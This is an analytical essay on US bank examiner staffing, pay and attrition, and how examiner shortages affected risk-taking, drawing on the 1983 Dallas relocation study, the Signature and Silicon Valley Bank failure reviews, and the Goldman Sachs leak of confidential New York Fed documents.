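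In late November 2026 the FDIC asked for comments, due in January 2027, on reforming its IT examinations. It asked how examiners could tell unsafe use of new technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. An examiner with a few days of IT training would find it hard to make that distinction.

### Why examiners earn more than other officials

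Most federal office workers in the US are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Congress exempted the financial supervisors because the scale couldn't compete with banks. The FDIC and the OCC set their own pay, but a 1989 law requires them and several other financial agencies to share pay information with one another and Congress and to try to keep their pay comparable. The law was meant to stop the agencies from bidding against one another for the same people, and it doesn't tie their pay to what banks offer.

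The exemption makes a large difference at the start of a career. A grade 7 trainee at the FDIC has a base salary of $58,000, while grade 7 on the General Schedule starts at $43,106, according to *2026 Base GS Pay Scale* (2026), a copy of the official table from Collin County, Texas. The FDIC therefore pays 35% more before both scales adjust for local costs. The trainee amounts below come from the FDIC's *FIS Pay*.

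| FDIC post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Trainee, Albuquerque | $68,631 |
| Trainee, Atlanta | $71,798 |
| Trainee, Chicago | $75,899 |
| Trainee, Boston | $77,146 |
| Grade 15 ombudsman, Chicago or Dallas | $176,919 to $257,500 |

The last row comes from a 2026 FDIC vacancy. The job isn't an examiner's, but it shows how high the agency's pay scale goes. The law caps General Schedule pay at a little under $200,000, even at grade 15.

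The FDIC raised trainees' base salary to $54,000 in 2022 because recruiting had become difficult, according to a fact sheet from the NTEU, the union that represented its staff. It also had to raise the minimum rates at grades 9 and 11, because otherwise promoted trainees would have gained very little. By early 2025 the trainee base had reached $58,000, and it has stayed there since.

### How the pay compares with a bank's

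Banks don't publish pay scales for the jobs that examiners move into, such as loan review, risk management and compliance. The same title can mean a clerk at one bank and a senior manager at another. So the size of the pay gap is uncertain, and most evidence for it comes from people's behavior rather than pay data.

In the FDIC's survey of departing staff, about 41% were retiring, 25.5% had resigned for a job at a bank or elsewhere in the private sector, and nearly 16% were transferring to another federal agency. The rest gave no reason. Among those who gave a reason other than retirement, about three in five went to the private sector. These figures cover all FDIC staff, so the share among examiners could be higher or lower. Some of those who changed jobs will have left for reasons other than money.

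Banks were also short of staff at the time. In Bank Director's 2022 pay survey, 78% of respondents said that hiring or keeping people was harder in 2021 than in previous years, and 43% felt pressure from rising pay for key positions.

Salary comparisons leave out several benefits of working for the FDIC. According to its *Financial Institution Specialist* page, updated in April 2026, trainees can get up to $60,000 towards their student loans and may get a $10,000 bonus when they earn their commission. If a bank offered a trainee in Atlanta 20% more than her $71,798 salary, she would earn an extra $14,360 a year. If the FDIC would have repaid $10,000 of her loans each year for six years, losing those repayments would offset most of the raise during that time, while a trainee without loans would keep all of it.

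FDIC staff also qualify for a federal pension, but only after five years of federal service. An examiner who leaves as soon as she has her commission, after three and a half years, gets back only her own contributions. But a young employee may not care much about a pension that starts in her sixties, and five years' service earns her a pension of only about 5% of her salary. The commissioning bonus pays out sooner, but it only rewards her for staying until she qualifies, and she can leave once she has been paid.

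Other parts of the job make the FDIC less attractive than a bank. Examiners spend nights away from home, more in some field offices than in others, and the agency can move them to another city. Bank staff travel less, though their hours may be longer. The FDIC's strongest advantage used to be job security, but in 2025 it dismissed recent recruits and withdrew job offers, so graduates comparing the two employers now have good reason to give that advantage less weight.

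### Why young examiners were leaving

Resignations among FDIC examiners were already rising before the cuts, from 38 in 2020 to 83 in 2021, 85 in 2022 and 100 in 2023. The overall attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, rose from about 4% to 7%, then fell to 6% because fewer examiners retired in 2023. That drop could have made the problem seem to be easing, even though resignations were still rising.

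New examiners were the most likely to leave. In an internal assessment from March 2023, the FDIC found a turnover rate of 15.4% among early-career examiners with two years of training, compared with 4.3% among its other employees with two years of service. Both groups had the same employer, benefits and short tenure, so the difference probably has something to do with examiners' work or their value to other employers. Travel, the Technical Examination and offers from banks are all plausible causes, but the assessment can't separate their effects.

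A frustrating job may also push people out. After the bank failures of 2023, law professor Arthur Wilmarth told American Banker that the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had not backed up their examiners' warnings with timely action. Harassment was another problem. More than a third of the 2,300 FDIC employees who answered an Inspector General survey had experienced or witnessed it, though most felt safe and respected. The FDIC has since set up independent offices to handle complaints, and tightened rules and security at the residence where staff stay when they come to Washington for training. By March 2026 it had dealt with 25 of the Inspector General's 30 recommendations on harassment.

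Between January 2018 and January 2023, the FDIC division that examines banks for soundness lost nearly 200 more people than it hired, about 9% of its staff. The division for consumer law had a net loss of more than 100, or 14%. Yet the FDIC had decided during those years that both divisions needed more people. Its New York office was so short of examiners that it fell behind in its work on Signature Bank, which failed in 2023.

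The FDIC's workforce has grown in crises and shrunk afterwards. William Isaac, its chairman from 1981 to 1985, told Bank Director that the agency had about 3,000 staff when he joined in 1978 and later reached 21,000, mainly because it needed people to deal with failed banks. An agency can bring in contractors to sell a failed bank's assets, but it can't hire commissioned examiners that way, and an examiner who starts training when a crisis begins will probably finish after it is over.

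### The cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the new administration froze hiring and told agencies to plan for one new employee for every four who left. It also offered federal staff deferred resignation, which let them stop work but keep their pay for several months. By March, 453 FDIC employees had accepted, and the agency had dismissed about 162 probationary employees, mostly recent hires. The Inspector General did not record how many of them were trainee examiners. The FDIC also withdrew job offers, which left fewer qualified examiners in important roles, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*.

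The FDIC had more than 6,300 employees at the end of 2024 and just over 5,000 on 1 January 2026. During 2025, 593 took deferred resignation, 289 took early retirement or a buyout, and 481 left in other ways, mostly ordinary resignations and retirements. The agency suspended its programme for keeping staff and preparing successors during these departures (Reg Report, *FDIC suspends worker retention, succession management program*, 2025), probably when it needed the programme most.

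The FDIC kept a larger share of its examiner posts than of its other jobs. The figures below are from *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget* (Gentry, 2025), a memo by the agency's chief financial officer, and are for budgeted posts, some of which may be empty.

| Authorised posts | Original 2025 budget | 2026 budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk examiners, who check soundness | 1,733 | 1,506 | −13.1% |
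| Compliance examiners, who check consumer law | 479 | 378 | −21.1% |
| All staff except the Inspector General's | 6,723 | 5,386 | −19.9% |

In *2026 FDIC Operating Budget*, Travis Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, said a "weeks-long, rigorous review" had identified jobs the agency could cut and still fulfill its core mission. Gentry said the remaining examiners could carry out every full examination the law requires, partly because there are fewer banks to examine. He attributed most of the loss of risk examiners to deferred resignations and vacancies. Only 65 of the 227 posts were lost because the work changed, mainly through a plan to assign fewer dedicated examiners to banks with between $10 billion and $30 billion in assets.

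This argument has some force, but the FDIC partly decides how much work there is. It now examines most banks with between $350 million and $3 billion in assets less often for consumer compliance, and it cut compliance examiners to match. On 2 December 2026 it announced plans to make those examinations less intense and to raise the threshold for enforcement (Jon Hill, *FDIC To Ease Consumer Compliance Exams In 'Reorientation'*, Law360, 2026). A smaller staff can meet these smaller targets, but that doesn't show whether consumers or the insurance fund are as well protected as before.

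The Inspector General was more cautious, warning in March 2025 that the FDIC might struggle to finish the year's required examinations. A year later she repeated the agency's assurance that it could meet its legal duties, but said the full effect of the cuts was still unknown. She also noted that bad debts remained high in commercial property, car loans and credit cards, although the banking sector as a whole was healthy.

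The FDIC inspector general's office is shrinking too. Congress sets its budget, although the money comes from the deposit insurance fund. For fiscal 2027 the President requested 13% less than the year before, enough for 97 full-time equivalent staff (FDIC OIG, 2026). The office previously had authority for 153. Nearly everything the public knows about why FDIC examiners leave comes from this office, so a smaller one would make the next staffing problem harder to detect.

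### How many recruits make 100 examiners

To have 100 more commissioned examiners in four years, the FDIC would need to hire 100 ÷ (1 − *a*)⁴ trainees now, where *a* is the share of trainees who leave each year. With 15.4% leaving each year, about 51% remain after four years, so it would need to hire 196.

The Inspector General did not say what period the 15.4% covers. If it covers both years of training, 72% of recruits remain after four years and 140 are enough. The table compares both readings with a case in which trainees leave only as often as other new staff. It spreads the $400,000 training cost evenly over the four years and assumes that people leave at the end of each year.

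| | 15.4% leave each year | 15.4% leave every two years | 4.3% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits at the start | 196 | 140 | 120 |
| Left after two years | 140 | 118 | 110 |
| Left after four years | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Total training cost | $62 million | $50 million | $45 million |

The 4.3% seems more likely to be an annual rate than a two-year one. In a normal year before the pandemic, 6% to 7% of all FDIC staff left, including retirees, so 4.3% a year is believable for new employees in other jobs. If it covered two years, only about 2% of them would be leaving each year, which is very low. If the rate is annual, each commissioned examiner costs the FDIC about $620,000, including what it spends training people who leave.

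The estimate of 196 may be too high. The 15.4% dates from a time when employers were competing hard for staff, and young examiners may be less keen to move in a weaker job market. Training now takes 42 months at most, which cuts the number to 180. But the estimate may also be too low, because it allows nothing extra for trainees who stay to the end and then fail the Technical Examination.

If 6% of the 1,506 risk examiners leave each year, as in 2023, the FDIC loses about 90. It would need to hire about 176 trainees a year to replace them all with commissioned examiners, or somewhat fewer if the 1,506 posts include trainees, which Gentry's memo does not specify. A limit of one hire for every four departures would allow only 23 hires, about 12 of whom would earn a commission. The limit applied to whole agencies, so the FDIC could hire more examiners by giving them places that open up when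 other staff leave.

The FDIC has started recruiting again. In a notice for 2026, it invited applications from people who would graduate by 30 June. Anyone who started that summer has until about the end of 2029 to earn a commission and will need experienced examiners to learn from. Before the cuts, the Inspector General calculated that 53% of the FDIC's supervisory examiners would be eligible to retire by 2027.

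## Savings institutions in 1983 and Signature Bank in 2023, when examiners were missing

Experienced examiners will be scarcer until the FDIC's new trainees earn their commissions. How much that matters depends on what banks do when fewer people check them, which is hard to measure. Agencies send more examiners to the banks that worry them, and those banks also fail more often, so a simple comparison would make examiners look harmful. As with fees, a fair test needs a change unrelated to the banks' condition, such as the sudden loss of supervisors in five southern states in 1983.

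### Two field agents for almost 500 institutions

In 1983, savings institutions had their own federal supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington, which Congress replaced with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989. Each of the country's 12 districts had a regional Home Loan Bank that lent to the savings institutions in its area and also supervised them, although those institutions owned it.

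Two groups of staff shared the work. Examiners employed by the Board read the books and checked compliance with technical rules, but had no authority to judge what a loan was worth or to ask for corrections. Supervisory agents, who worked for the regional banks, had a job closer to a modern bank examiner's. They visited institutions, assessed their loans and managers, and pressed directors to fix problems. In the 2017 draft of their study of this episode, the Federal Reserve economists Kandrac and Schlusche traced the division to lobbying by the industry, which blamed many failures in the Great Depression on examiners with too much discretion.

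The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had wanted the district's headquarters moved from Little Rock to Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence weakened. The Board approved it in 1983, and the office moved a few months later, in September. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Almost all of the other eleven were clerks or junior assistants.

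Only two field agents remained, William Churchill and Charles Brooks. They divided a district of 550,000 square miles along the Red River and were responsible for almost 500 institutions, nearly 250 each. Later in the savings crisis, three institutions per supervisor was considered a full load.

The district's president had warned before the move that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market". Replacing the staff took longer because the White House budget office ordered job cuts at the end of 1983, and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners. Trainees made up 43% of its examiners in fiscal 1984, compared with 22% nationally. Examinations per institution fell by 28% in the year after the move, and many of the remaining ones lasted less than a day instead of several days.

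In early 1986 the Board borrowed 250 staff from the other eleven districts for six weeks. The number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, and many institutions had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

### What the institutions did while nobody came

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses the move as a natural experiment. The official reason for the move was better access to transport, especially Dallas's airport, and a government survey beforehand found no clear support or opposition among the district's institutions. These institutions stayed under the same rules as those in other districts, so any change in their behaviour would reflect supervision rather than regulation.

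The researchers compared the 167 federally chartered institutions in the district with federally chartered ones elsewhere. They left out state-chartered institutions because state rules varied. They measured each group's change from before the move to after it, then took the difference between the two. Their main data run from December 1981 to June 1985.

Risk here means the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans to buy land and build on it, and subsidiaries that did business the institutions could not do themselves. Congress had widened access to these investments in 1980 and 1982, so few managers had much experience with them. Institutions in the ninth district started with more of them, 9.8% of assets compared with 7.3% elsewhere, but the two groups' shares changed in parallel in the year before the move.

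| Outcome in the ninth district, relative to others | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, share of assets | Up 3.3 to 5.0 points |
| Total assets | 15% to 21% more growth |
| Reported capital, share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| Capital from nonstandard accounting items, share of assets | Up 1.0 to 1.3 points |
| Core capital, share of assets | Down about 1 point |

The estimate for risky investments is an average over the period after the move. The gap kept widening and exceeded seven points by the end of 1985.

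The three rows on capital show what an examiner might have caught. The institutions in the district looked slightly safer on paper, but they were counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses on assets they had sold as capital. Without these items, their capital fell by about a percentage point, a large drop for institutions whose net worth had averaged 3.9% of assets before the move.

The gap stopped widening when the 250 outside staff arrived, although they knew nothing about the institutions beforehand. The timing is some evidence that supervision was the cause, but oil prices collapsed in the same months, which would have discouraged property lending in Texas and Louisiana anyway.

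### More failures, and dearer ones

To estimate how many extra failures followed, the researchers first measured how strongly risky investments and weak capital predicted failure in the other districts. They couldn't use the ninth district because the lack of supervisors had also delayed closures there. By that estimate, the extra risk in the ninth district raised the odds of failure by 30%. In other districts 26% of institutions failed between 1983 and 1990, so this is an increase of about five percentage points.

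The study translates this into about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurer for savings institutions $5.4 billion, or over $10 billion in 2018 dollars. But a five-point increase in the failure rate produces 24 failures only if the district had about 480 institutions, so the figure seems to include the state-chartered ones that the study otherwise leaves out. For the 167 federally chartered institutions alone, I get about eight additional failures and, at the same average cost, a loss of about $1.9 billion.

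Failures in the district were also unusually expensive. The insurer's losses there averaged 81% of the failed institutions' assets, compared with 36% in Topeka, the next most expensive district. A gap of about 30 percentage points remained after allowing for the condition of each institution and the local economy. Healthy institutions that took over failed ones in the district accepted 9 to 12 percentage points less of their assets, which left more bad loans with the insurer. Insolvent institutions also stayed open longer. A year before failing, the district's institutions had two to three times the odds of already being below the minimum capital requirement.

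### Was it oil, or Texas?

The obvious alternative explanation is the energy boom and bust of those years. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Both states produced little oil, but Arkansas institutions increased their risky investments by about five points more. Comparing the ninth district with five other oil-producing states gave results close to the main estimate. Texas, famous for its reckless lenders, did not account for the pattern either, since its institutions took on no more extra risk than those in the district's other four states.

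The effect was about the same whatever the institutions' capital. If the district's institutions had instead been gambling to recover from losses, the weakest should have taken the most additional risk.

Commercial banks provide the best check because they lent in the same towns under different supervisors. The researchers matched each savings institution with the two most similar commercial banks in its district and found no significant rise in risky lending among the ninth district's banks. They describe the estimates, 0.003 to 0.004, as three orders of magnitude smaller than those for savings institutions, but this is probably a mix-up over units. The margins of error are also hundreds of times smaller, as expected if the bank figures were fractions and the others percentages. The rise at commercial banks would then be 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the rise at savings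 institutions. That difference still supports the researchers' conclusion, but less strongly than they suggest.

The study has many institutions but only one district that lost its supervisors, so anything else that happened only to savings institutions there in late 1983 would look like an effect of the move, and no comparison group can fix this. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if shocks varied from county to county, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. I still find the explanation convincing, because any other cause would have to affect Arkansas as well as Texas, and savings institutions much more than banks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published article, reaches the same conclusions.

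Conditions in 1983 also made trouble especially likely, because savings institutions had new powers, little capital and insured depositors who had no reason to watch them. Well-capitalised banks might respond less to an absent supervisor.

### Signature Bank's missing team

Forty years later, the FDIC had a less extreme shortage of examiners at a much larger bank. Signature Bank of New York grew from $43 billion in assets at the end of 2017 to $118 billion at the end of 2021, and about nine-tenths of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It failed on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC's chief risk officer reviewed what had gone wrong, with a team from outside the division that supervised the bank (FDIC 2023).

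Signature was large enough to have a dedicated team of examiners, but the FDIC never staffed that team adequately between 2017 and 2023. Its New York region had 61 authorised posts for examiners of large banks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Signature Oversight Hampered by Lack of New York Staff*. Since 2020, an average of 40% of these posts, or about 24, had been empty or filled by temporary staff. Officials blamed New York's cost of living, better pay at banks and other regulators, and competition from other parts of the FDIC. The job of examiner-in-charge was especially hard to fill. The region advertised it twice in late 2021 and early 2022 and found no qualified applicants, according to a passage of the FDIC's review quoted by bankregblog, a blog on bank regulation. Until the FDIC dropped the requirement, anyone who took such a job had to commit to five years at the same bank.

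The region covered the gaps with temporary staff, so the hours look respectable. The table lists those hours and the number of targeted reviews, which are examinations of a single subject. The last column includes one review that the FDIC could not show took place.

| Examination cycle | Planned hours | Actual hours | Reviews planned | Cancelled, postponed or undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,972 | 11,128 | 19 | 6 |
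| 2018 | 13,559 | 10,531 | 10 | 4 |
| 2019 | 11,749 | 13,234 | 7 | 2 |
| 2020 | 11,194 | 13,967 | 6 | 3 |
| 2021 | 13,288 | 12,945 | 7 | 0 |

In Signature Bank's 2020 cycle, examiners spent 25% more hours than planned, yet half of the planned reviews did not take place. A New York official told the FDIC's reviewers that some reviews took longer than they would have with a stable, experienced team. Counting hours or posts therefore overstates what a team without that stability and experience can do.

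The examiners' work was also late. Examiners are supposed to finish a targeted review and discuss it with the bank's managers within 50 to 60 days, then send a formal letter within another 45. Of 36 letters, 17 came at least 250 days after the review began. The bank received its annual report for 2021 in December 2022, 347 days after the period it covered, about twice the usual time for a bank supervised in this way.

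In March 2022 examiners reviewed Signature Bank's governance and found serious weaknesses. They told its managers in May but did not send a letter with the findings until January 2023, because the regional office was holding it until the previous year's report was finished. In that report, issued in December, examiners described oversight by the bank's directors and managers as satisfactory, but in the letter, sent about 40 days later, they said governance needed improvement. The bank's response to the most serious findings was due on 9 March, three days before it failed.

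Staff shortages explain only part of this. Regional officials attributed most of the late letters to poor drafts that needed rewriting, and holding back a finished review was a management decision. An outside firm that reviewed the failure for the inspector general also found that the FDIC had repeatedly delayed its work and missed chances to raise concerns, according to the ABA Banking Journal. FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* includes the firm's six recommendations, one of which was to rethink how the agency attracts, keeps and allocates staff, especially for large banks. That recommendation was still open in February 2026.

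### Silicon Valley Bank's falling hours

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of Silicon Valley Bank on the same day as the FDIC's report. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so assets per employee rose by about 41%, not adjusted for inflation. Supervisors spent fewer hours on Silicon Valley Bank while it was growing rapidly. News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, an archived press article, reports a drop of more than 40% between 2017 and 2020.

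In early 2021 Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in assets and moved from the Federal Reserve's regional programme to its large-bank one, a change staff called a "cliff effect". In March 2021 the San Francisco Reserve Bank asked for 12 more people to make a team of 20. It received approval in June, but the team had 15 people by December 2022. The bank's previous examiners came mostly from a pool used for smaller banks, and the Federal Reserve thought they might have lacked experience with such a complex firm.

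But the Federal Reserve named other causes unrelated to headcount. In 2018 it raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Staff also felt pressure from Federal Reserve leaders to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the regional programme had not adapted its approach as the bank grew and became more complex.

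### What a post-mortem leaves out

Both reviews looked for mistakes after a bank had failed, when it was already clear which risks had mattered. The Federal Reserve warned that its report had the benefit of hindsight and was completed in less than seven weeks. Several other large-bank teams in the FDIC's New York region also had many vacancies, but their banks did not fail that March. A comparison with those banks would reveal more about staffing than the record of one failed bank can.

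A full team would have saved Signature only if several things had happened. Faster reviews would have had to lead to an earlier downgrade, which the FDIC now thinks would have been prudent in the second half of 2021. The downgrade would have had to lead to enforcement, and the bank's managers, who were generally dismissive of the FDIC's findings, would have had to respond by relying less on uninsured deposits. The bank would then still have had to survive the run. Each step is plausible, but all of them together are much less likely than any one alone.

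Examiners had identified the liquidity weakness that brought Signature down. The FDIC had lowered the bank's liquidity rating to 3 in 2019, and none of the cancelled or postponed reviews was about liquidity. At Silicon Valley Bank, too, the supervisory team warned senior officials in December 2022 that liquidity was the greatest exposure in a recession. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that US supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Acting on what examiners know is therefore harder than finding the problems, and it depends as much on an agency's leaders as on its headcount.

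A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023), who had links to the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, called the Federal Reserve's review "selective and incomplete". The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* highlighted the Fed's concession that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, and noted that depositors tried to withdraw a quarter of the bank's balance sheet in about ten hours. Agencies also have a reason to emphasise staffing when they review themselves, because a shortage of people is less embarrassing than bad judgement and strengthens their case for a bigger budget. However, the FDIC also criticised its own managers.

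### What another hour of supervision achieves

How an agency divides its time is a more useful guide to the value of extra staff. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied the work hours of Federal Reserve supervisors using a structural model, which assumes that people make choices for consistent reasons and infers those reasons from the choices.

In the simplest model of this kind, an agency has a fixed number of hours to divide among its banks. Each additional hour spent on a bank reduces its risk by less than the one before. The agency weights each bank by how much it cares about that bank failing. It does best when the weighted reduction in risk from one more hour is the same at every bank, because otherwise it could gain by moving an hour from one bank to another. Economists call this common value the shadow cost of the limit on hours.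 It measures what the agency would gain from one more hour, and therefore the value of the last examiner hired.

Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that supervision significantly reduces bank risk. They also found large economies of scale, so a bank ten times the size needs far less than ten times the hours for the same reduction in risk. Planned examination hours for Signature roughly halved per billion dollars of assets between 2017 and 2022, but a sensible agency would plan for part of that fall as a bank grew. The more serious problem was that the 2022 plan relied on the bank's size in March 2021, $85 billion, although it had grown to $118 billion by the end of that year.

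The researchers also found that the Federal Reserve gives disproportionate weight to larger banks, particularly since 2008, when it moved resources towards them. That shift increased the average risk across all banks, but it could still be sound. Suppose an hour of supervision cuts the chance of failure by 0.002 percentage points at a small bank and by 0.001 at a large one. Moving the hour to the large bank raises average risk, but the move makes sense if a large bank's failure would do more than twice the damage.

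The shadow cost was high around the financial crisis, so extra examiners would have been worth most when it was too late to train them. The estimates assume that the Federal Reserve divided its hours sensibly by its own standards. If habit or office politics partly determined the allocation, their effects would wrongly appear in the model as preferences.

Two earlier studies, which Kandrac and Schlusche summarise, tested the effect of modest differences in supervisory attention more directly. Rezende and Wu used rules that require more frequent examinations for some banks than for others, and found that the banks examined more often had fewer loan losses. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared banks ranked among the largest in their region, which get more attention, with similar banks ranked lower elsewhere. The top-ranked banks had fewer delinquent loans but set aside similar reserves. Both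 results suggest that extra examiners still do some good at an agency that is working normally.

In the state banking departments that Agarwal and colleagues compared, however, examiners' experience seemed to matter more than their number. Staffing varied far less among those departments than it did in the ninth district before and after the move. A supervisor that loses nearly everyone who visits firms can expect those firms to take more risk within months. The evidence from the 1983 move and the 2023 reviews does not show how much a supervisor loses by cutting one examiner in eight, roughly the share of risk-examiner posts that the FDIC is cutting. The ninth district lost experience and headcount at the same time, so its history cannot show which mattered more.

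## Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed, when examiners move to the banks

Examiners' experience makes them attractive to banks as well as useful to supervisors, and better pay explains some of their moves to banks. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a supervisor and the firms it supervises, worry mainly that an examiner may go easy on a bank that could hire her later, and that a former examiner may bring confidential information to her new employer. Goldman Sachs received such information in 2014, and the enforcement cases that followed left an unusually detailed record.

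### How the documents reached Goldman

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed) oversees Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that became a bank holding company in 2008. Rohit Bansal was a New York Fed examiner from 2007, Courthouse News reported, and eventually led the supervision of a mid-sized New York bank that the Federal Reserve calls Bank A. He left the New York Fed in March 2014. According to New York State's settlement with Goldman, described in American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*, the New York Fed had forced him to resign for taking his work BlackBerry abroad without permission and falsifying records to hide it. Goldman apparently didn't know this when it hired him.

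Bansal started at Goldman on 21 July 2014 as an associate in the group that advises financial companies. Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director, oversaw much of his work. Jiampietro had also worked for a bank regulator, as an adviser to the FDIC's chair, before he joined Goldman in 2011. He had built a business advising regional banks, including Bank A, on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and on how supervisors would view a merger. He expected Bansal's knowledge of supervision to help clients with their merger applications, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a judge's ruling in the case against Jiampietro.

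Examination reports, CAMELS ratings and examiners' working papers are confidential supervisory information. They remain the supervisor's property, and using or disclosing them without its permission is illegal. Jason Gross, a friend of Bansal's who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him about 35 such documents on about 20 occasions, according to New York State.

The leaked material included parts of a draft framework that the Federal Reserve was testing for judging how well a bank manages risk across all its businesses. Bansal had used it to examine Bank A. On 18 August he emailed it to Jiampietro, described it as "highly confidential" and asked him not to distribute it. Jiampietro agreed and said he would review it on a plane the next day. On 21 August Goldman gave a presentation to another bank, Bank B, with passages copied or paraphrased from the framework and from an internal Federal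 Reserve survey. Goldman was offering information that law-abiding rivals could not, because a bank that has seen the examiners' draft criteria can prepare its answers in advance.

In September Bank A was considering a merger that would take it past $50 billion in assets, then the threshold for stricter supervision, and its supervisory score for management could have complicated approval. Its supervisors were due to tell it its new rating on 24 September. The evening before, Bansal had dinner with former New York Fed colleagues and then emailed Jiampietro that the management score would not improve. The two spoke by phone from 10:40 to 10:50 pm. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they talked for 61 minutes. He denied revealing the rating on that call, but he shared it with colleagues at Goldman the next day.

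During a conference call on 26 September, Bansal emailed confidential material to a Goldman partner and others. The partner recognised it as confidential and alerted the compliance department. Goldman dismissed Bansal and Jiampietro a week later and reported the matter to the authorities.

### Seven years of penalties

The consequences continued until 2022. The federal actions in the table come from Federal Reserve Board announcements (2015, 2016, 2022). Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs To Pay $50 Milion Fine To NY Regulator* covers the state's settlement, and Compliance Week reported the end of the federal order.

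| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The New York Fed dismisses Gross and refers the matter to prosecutors |
| October 2015 | Goldman pays New York State $50 million and admits that it failed to supervise Bansal |
| November 2015 | Bansal and Gross plead guilty to misdemeanour theft and are out of banking for good |
| August 2016 | The Federal Reserve fines Goldman $36.3 million and brings charges against Jiampietro |
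| November 2021 | The Federal Reserve ends its order against Goldman |
| April 2022 | Jiampietro accepts a permanent ban from banking |

Goldman also agreed to a three-year ban on new consulting work that required the state to release confidential information. Its two penalties total $86.3 million, about 1% of its 2014 profit of roughly $8.5 billion. A federal judge sentenced Bansal to two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, although prosecutors had sought up to a year in prison, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

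Jiampietro fought his case for more than five years. In the notice of charges published with its *Order to Cease and Desist*, the Federal Reserve Board alleged that he had asked Bansal to obtain documents, and sought a $337,500 fine and a ban. *Fed penalizes Goldman Sachs for use of confidential data* (Ingram, 2016) reported that his lawyer called the allegations demonstrably false. Jiampietro argued that client banks routinely sent Goldman confidential supervisory information, that dozens of colleagues passed it around and that nobody had trained him to recognise it. The Board's findings partly support him, since it concluded that Goldman had lacked adequate policies and training from at least 2012. But his 2013 performance review had warned him not to email regulatory orders around, and he had signed letters to clients acknowledging the restriction.

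The first judge's recommendation was thrown out after the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 on how agencies appoint administrative law judges. In December 2021 a second judge found that the undisputed evidence showed misconduct, but left the question of Jiampietro's culpability to a hearing. Jiampietro accepted the ban four months later. The Board's announcement mentioned no fine and no finding on whether he had asked for the documents.

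### What the cooling-off rule covered

Bansal was already subject to a cooling-off period. A 2004 law imposes one on anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at a federal bank supervisor. For a year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank or its holding company as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Violators can be fined up to $250,000 and banned from the industry for up to five years.

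The rule did not prevent Bansal from joining Goldman, because he had led examinations of a different bank, Bank A, which was a Goldman client. Goldman's outside lawyers read the form he had signed as ruling out only direct dealings with Bank A, and concluded that he could work on its affairs internally. On his first day Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about the bank. But New York State found that Goldman had received a notice specifically forbidding him to work on any matter related to Bank A until early 2015, and had assigned him to the Bank A team anyway.

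The law counts people as consultants only if they work directly on a bank's matters, which gives the lawyers' reading some support. But helping to prepare advice that Goldman then sold to Bank A seems fairly direct, and the rule protects very little if former examiners can do everything for a bank they once examined except attend the meetings.

A stricter reading of the cooling-off restriction would have kept Bansal away from Bank A's merger, which was his main reason to find out the rating early. It wouldn't have stopped him from using the draft framework to win business from Bank B, because the cooling-off period applied only to Bank A. No cooling-off rule applied to Gross, who was still a New York Fed employee. Confidentiality law already prohibited what both men did. But Goldman did not monitor its email for confidential supervisory documents, and the leak came to light only because Bansal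 emailed the wrong person.

In November 2016, three months after it fined Goldman, the Federal Reserve extended the one-year restriction to more members of its large-bank teams. It also barred its officers from representing firms in dealings with its staff for a year after they left.

The case shows little sign that an examiner went easy on a future employer. Bansal applied to Goldman in April 2014, after he had left the New York Fed. Several executives at Bank A had a poor opinion of him, and Jiampietro had to assure them that Bansal would not be on the team covering them. Goldman wanted him for his knowledge of how supervisors think, which is a legitimate reason to hire a former examiner, but he then also supplied material that supervisors had written.

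### Carmen Segarra's recordings

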